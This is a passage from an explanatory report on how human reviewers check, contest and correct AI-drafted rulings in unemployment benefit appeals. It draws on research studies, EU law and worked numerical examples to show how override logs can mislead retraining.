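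Planting errors also makes them more common, which can change how people look for them. If an AI makes one serious error in 1,000 drafts and the agency plants ten more, reviewers will see errors 11 times as often. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that seven of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session.

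Reliable scores need many planted errors. With a true catch rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points for ten planted errors and 10 points for 92. An office where 20 referees each review five drafts with planted errors can therefore measure its overall catch rate fairly well but can't rank the referees. If their pay or promotion depended on the score, they would have a reason to hunt for the planted drafts and neglect the real ones.

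Testing referees on closed appeals is safe but may feel like an exam. Planting a faulty draft in a live appeal is more realistic, but a referee who misses the error would sign a wrong ruling about a real person. The software would have to hold every such ruling until someone replaced the draft and the referee reviewed the case again, delaying the claimant's decision.

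## Contesting AI advice and feeding corrections back

A claimant can contest a wrong ruling but cannot override it. Referees sometimes need to contest the Nevada tool's advice too, because overriding a draft corrects only that ruling. If the tool applies the wrong legal test, the mistake will return in the next draft unless the referee can persuade whoever maintains the tool to change it.

### One result or the basis for many

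*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), an account of how public defenders scrutinise AI, points out that people can contest a single output, a decision that relied on it, or the whole system. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls a correction local if it changes only one case and global if it also improves decisions in other cases.

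Their system, ArgEval, makes the difference easy to see. A language model reads policy documents and lists general arguments for and against each option. Each argument has a strength from 0 to 1 and a condition for when it applies. For a particular case, the software drops the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest. Several arguments on the same side, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, have a joint strength of

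1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If S is the joint strength of the arguments for an option, A the joint strength of those against it and b its starting score, the final score is

b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least A, and b − b(A − S) otherwise.

Suppose "deny" starts at 0.5 for the claimant who left her job over faulty wiring. "She did not report the hazard" supports denial with a strength of 0.6, and "The hazard was serious" opposes it with a strength of 0.4. The score is 0.6. If she proves that she reported the wiring, the first argument no longer applies to her, and this local correction lowers the score to 0.3. If a court rules that workers rarely need to report an obvious hazard, the agency could instead cut the argument's general strength from 0.6 to 0.1. Her score would then be 0.35, and the scores of everyone else the argument applies to would also change.

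Dejl and colleagues tried this with treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They took one patient for whom ArgEval had overrated two treatments, changed the strengths of some arguments and clarified the descriptions of two medical facts. Across 360 fictional patients and nine treatments, the share of recommendations that matched rules reviewed by an oncologist rose from 80% to 88%, a gain of about 250 recommendations. However, the researchers had deliberately started with a mediocre version, and the same language model also reached 88% when asked directly, without ArgEval. The experiment shows that corrections prompted by one case can improve many decisions, but the researchers made those corrections themselves, knowing the right answers, so it does not show that ordinary reviewers would make the right changes.

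### A contest from start to finish

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test: a person affected by a decision should be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. For the claimant, whose letter to her supervisor the tool never read, the process could work like this:

1. The ruling arrives with a list of its findings, the documents behind each one, an account of what the AI did and a deadline for objecting.
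2. The claimant selects the finding she disputes, "The claimant did not report the unsafe conditions", and indicates whether the problem is a false fact, a missing document, the wrong rule or something else.
3. She attaches the letter. The software links it to the finding and keeps the original ruling unchanged.
4. The software sends the contest to a second referee, who has the authority to change the outcome and took no part in the first decision.
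5. The second referee answers each disputed point by a fixed date and gives reasons.
6. If the objection succeeds, the agency corrects the ruling, pays the missing benefits and fixes any other record that relied on the finding.
7. A named member of staff finds out why the tool missed the letter and searches for other appeals with the same fault.

Opening a review should take less evidence than overturning a ruling. For example, a photograph of a letter is enough to open a review, even if the reviewer needs proof of the letter's date before overturning the ruling.

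The second referee can decide whether the letter changes the facts, but probably can't change the legal test in the tool's instructions. An objection to the test itself should go to whoever is responsible for it, with the claimant's case attached as an example.

The search for similar cases matters because many people never object. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of people applying for public services in the US and India, found that people needed an explanation to contest a denial, but that an explanation alone was not enough. Some were afraid to object or had no access to legal knowledge. If a fault in the tool led to 50 wrong denials and one in ten of those claimants appealed, correcting only the successful appeals would leave at least 45 people without their money.

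Some people will need help to object. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that helps social counsellors understand and challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. People may also ignore a contest button if they think it won't change anything, so *Designing for Disagreement* (2026) recommends checking where they give up and whether their objections ever change the system.

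A contest process also needs enough staff. In a trial of AI grading described in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), students submitted 185 appeals on about 850 papers. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 62 hours to review. Student satisfaction with the process was mixed.

Most discussion of contesting AI concerns appeals after a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that most submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics described it this way. Researchers on "contestability by design" also want people to be able to dispute a system while it is being built. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes a framework for this with five system features and six development practices, but nobody had validated it, and it gave practitioners little guidance. Before the first ruling goes out, claimants' advocates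 could dispute the list of documents the Nevada tool reads.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An explanation can help a person do better next time without helping them show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls the first of these recourse. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct and tells the person what to change. For example, "Report the hazard before you leave" is useful advice for a future job, but it doesn't help a claimant who did report the hazard.

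Much research on explaining AI decisions concerns counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. The claimant would immediately notice the error if told "You would have qualified if you had reported the wiring", but "You would have qualified if you had worked there for two more months" might be equally true and would not help her discover the missing letter. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The claimant could then ask what the system would recommend if she had complained in writing.

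Freiesleben and colleagues show that common explanation methods, even combined with common sense, can reveal only that a model makes errors somewhere among similar cases. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a particular decision.

| Evidence | What it shows | Example for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting models | Equally well-supported models disagree about the person | Two equally accurate versions of the tool recommend different outcomes |
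| Incorrect data | A corrected value would change the decision | The tool has the wrong date for her last day at work |
| Neglected evidence | Something the system did not consider outweighs its reasons | Her letter to the supervisor |

The claimant can supply the letter and may spot the wrong date if the screen shows it. Only the agency can run a second version of the tool, so it would have to do so and disclose any difference between the results.

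### What EU law gives the affected person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Laws that authorise such decisions must include their own safeguards.

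A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An agency whose referees signed every draft without reading it would struggle to argue that people made its decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not itself give a right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.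 It may have little practical effect on benefits decisions before December 2027, when the postponed rules for these high-risk systems start to apply.

An EU agency with a tool like Nevada's would need to tell the claimant whether a person made the decision, what the AI contributed, and which findings decided the outcome, although neither article prescribes a screen layout. Where Article 22 applies, the page would also need a way to reach someone with authority, space for the claimant's account and documents, and a button to contest the decision. The agency can explain the AI's contribution only if the referee's software recorded it.

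### Experiments on challenging an AI's reasons

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked an AI's step-by-step reasoning. They were right 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% of the time with three interactive formats, the best of which was a graph of the steps. The interactive formats also helped people find where an error began, which they need to do in the "flag the disputed finding" step.

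People can also contest AI advice by editing the reasoning behind it. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), 16 people used a system that displayed an AI's reasoning as a tree they could change. They reported more control and more awareness of the AI's assumptions than with a simpler editor. These results are participants' own ratings, so they don't show whether the edits were correct.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) also measured this in *Editable XAI*. Their 43 participants, mostly students, worked with rules that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the AI's rules. A second could write and edit them, and a third could also ask the AI to improve the group's edits.

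| | Read only | Edit | Edit with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's output for heart disease, with the rules visible | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data that matched the study's guideline rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People understood rules better when they had helped write them, but their edits made the AI much less accurate on the original data. On the data that matched the guidelines, the AI with edited rules did better, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Whether an edit counts as a correction therefore depends on which data it is judged against. If referees could rewrite the Nevada tool's rules, the agency would first have to test each change on appeals with established answers.

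People want a way to appeal regardless of how many errors it might correct. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Feature | Increase |
|---|---|
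| A person decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

People valued an appeal about as much at the system's lowest error rate as at its highest, within a margin of three percentage points. If they valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have valued them more when the system made more errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may also value an appeal because it shows respect, though some may have doubted that appeals to a worse system would work. The choices were hypothetical and the appeals were free. Still, an agency should not treat the popularity of its appeal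 button as evidence that appeals fix wrong rulings.

### Eight tutors who could not see their effect

Reviewers who send in corrections also need to know that someone uses them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires.

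After six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Made the work more stimulating, though still repetitive |
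| Peer sharing | Posted a conversation and comment for all the tutors | Created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Some used it to discuss hard cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to a student, who could not reply | Gave some tutors a more direct way to intervene |
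| AI behaviour change | Turned the tutors' feedback into new instructions for the assistant | Tutors valued it but wanted continuous changes |

The filter and peer sharing were the most popular features. The questionnaire results for peer sharing were less clear, because all but one tutor rated their connection with others the same or lower afterwards. The researchers suggest that the feature may have made the tutors more aware of what was missing.

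The tutors' sense of mastery rose in seven of the eight cases, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had good reason, since the team changed the assistant in response only once. The lecturer sensibly wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students, but this meant that the tutors wrote feedback every week and rarely saw a result. A better inbox could show them what had happened to their feedback, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone acted on it.

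The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One described seeing a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. If one tutor wants shorter hints and another wants fuller ones, someone has to decide between them before anyone can turn their feedback into instructions for the assistant. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show such disagreements and help people discuss them, but cannot settle them. The study describes one workplace in detail, but it had eight tutors and no comparison group, and it did not measure whether the assistant improved.

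Several of the changes resemble ideas from the group's earlier workshops. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. When they designed their own interfaces, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. One added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, similar to the later peer sharing.

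Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and provided only a button to finish the task. This makes oversight more bearable by discouraging people from regrading everything but, as with IBM's form field, the log doesn't show whether someone checked a value or never opened it.

The workshops also showed how corrections can become one-sided. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away. Another preferred to raise the grades of students whom the AI had marked too strictly. If most graders felt this way, their corrections would raise too many grades and lower too few, and an AI trained on them would become too lenient.

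### Learning from override logs

An organisation can use overrides to correct a system by fixing a faulty data source, rewriting the system's instructions, adding the overridden case to a set of tests, or retraining the model to give the answers that reviewers settled on. Retraining needs the most care because it treats every final decision in the log as correct.

Suppose the Nevada tool can detect a scanned letter but can't read it. In 100 of 1,000 appeals, the letter shows that the claimant should win, but the tool recommends "deny". The tool is right in the other 900. Referees open the scan and correct the ruling in 40 of those 100 appeals. They also wrongly override 45 of the 900 correct recommendations.

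| | Other appeals | Appeals with a scanned letter |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 |
| AI recommendation | Right | Wrong |
| Accepted | 855 | 60 |
| Overridden | 45 | 40 |
| Right decisions in the log | 855 | 40 |
| What a retrained model learns | The right answer | "Deny" |
| Retrained model's errors | 0 | 100 |

If the retrained model learns the most common final decision for each kind of appeal, the 45 mistaken overrides have no effect, which is helpful. But 60 of the 100 appeals with scanned letters ended in denial, so the model learns to deny them all. The 40 corrections also have no effect, and the new model makes the same 100 errors as the old one. It would learn the right answer only if referees corrected more than half of these appeals.

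Training only on the overrides would not solve the problem, because 45 of the 85 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Testing a new model against the log would also mislead the agency. The old tool's output matches the final decision in 915 appeals, so it appears to be 91.5% accurate. A perfect model's output would match in only 895, or 89.5%, so the agency would reject it and keep the old tool, which can't read scans.

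Reason codes, the short explanations that reviewers pick from a menu, can send developers after the wrong fault. A reviewer in a hurry may choose the first one that sounds plausible. If the tool ignored a letter but the reviewer chose "wrong law", the developers could spend a month on citations while the tool continued to ignore letters. The codes are more useful if reviewers can attach the missed letter or choose "not sure", and if developers read a sample of cases before acting on the totals for each code.

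Selection also biases the feedback. Tutors who filter for interesting conversations will write little about dull ones, and appeals come disproportionately from people who know how to object. A random sample avoids both biases. The agency could have experts decide 200 of the 1,000 appeals from the original files, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the referee's decision. About 20 of these appeals would include a scanned letter, and if the experts read the letters correctly, they would approve all of those. That would show the fault far more clearly than the 60 denials and 40 approvals in the log.

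The agency could then enable the tool to read scans, test it on other appeals that experts had decided, and reopen the 60 wrong denials. It should also tell the referees who corrected the other 40 that they were right and what has changed as a result. The tutors rarely learned such things about their own feedback.
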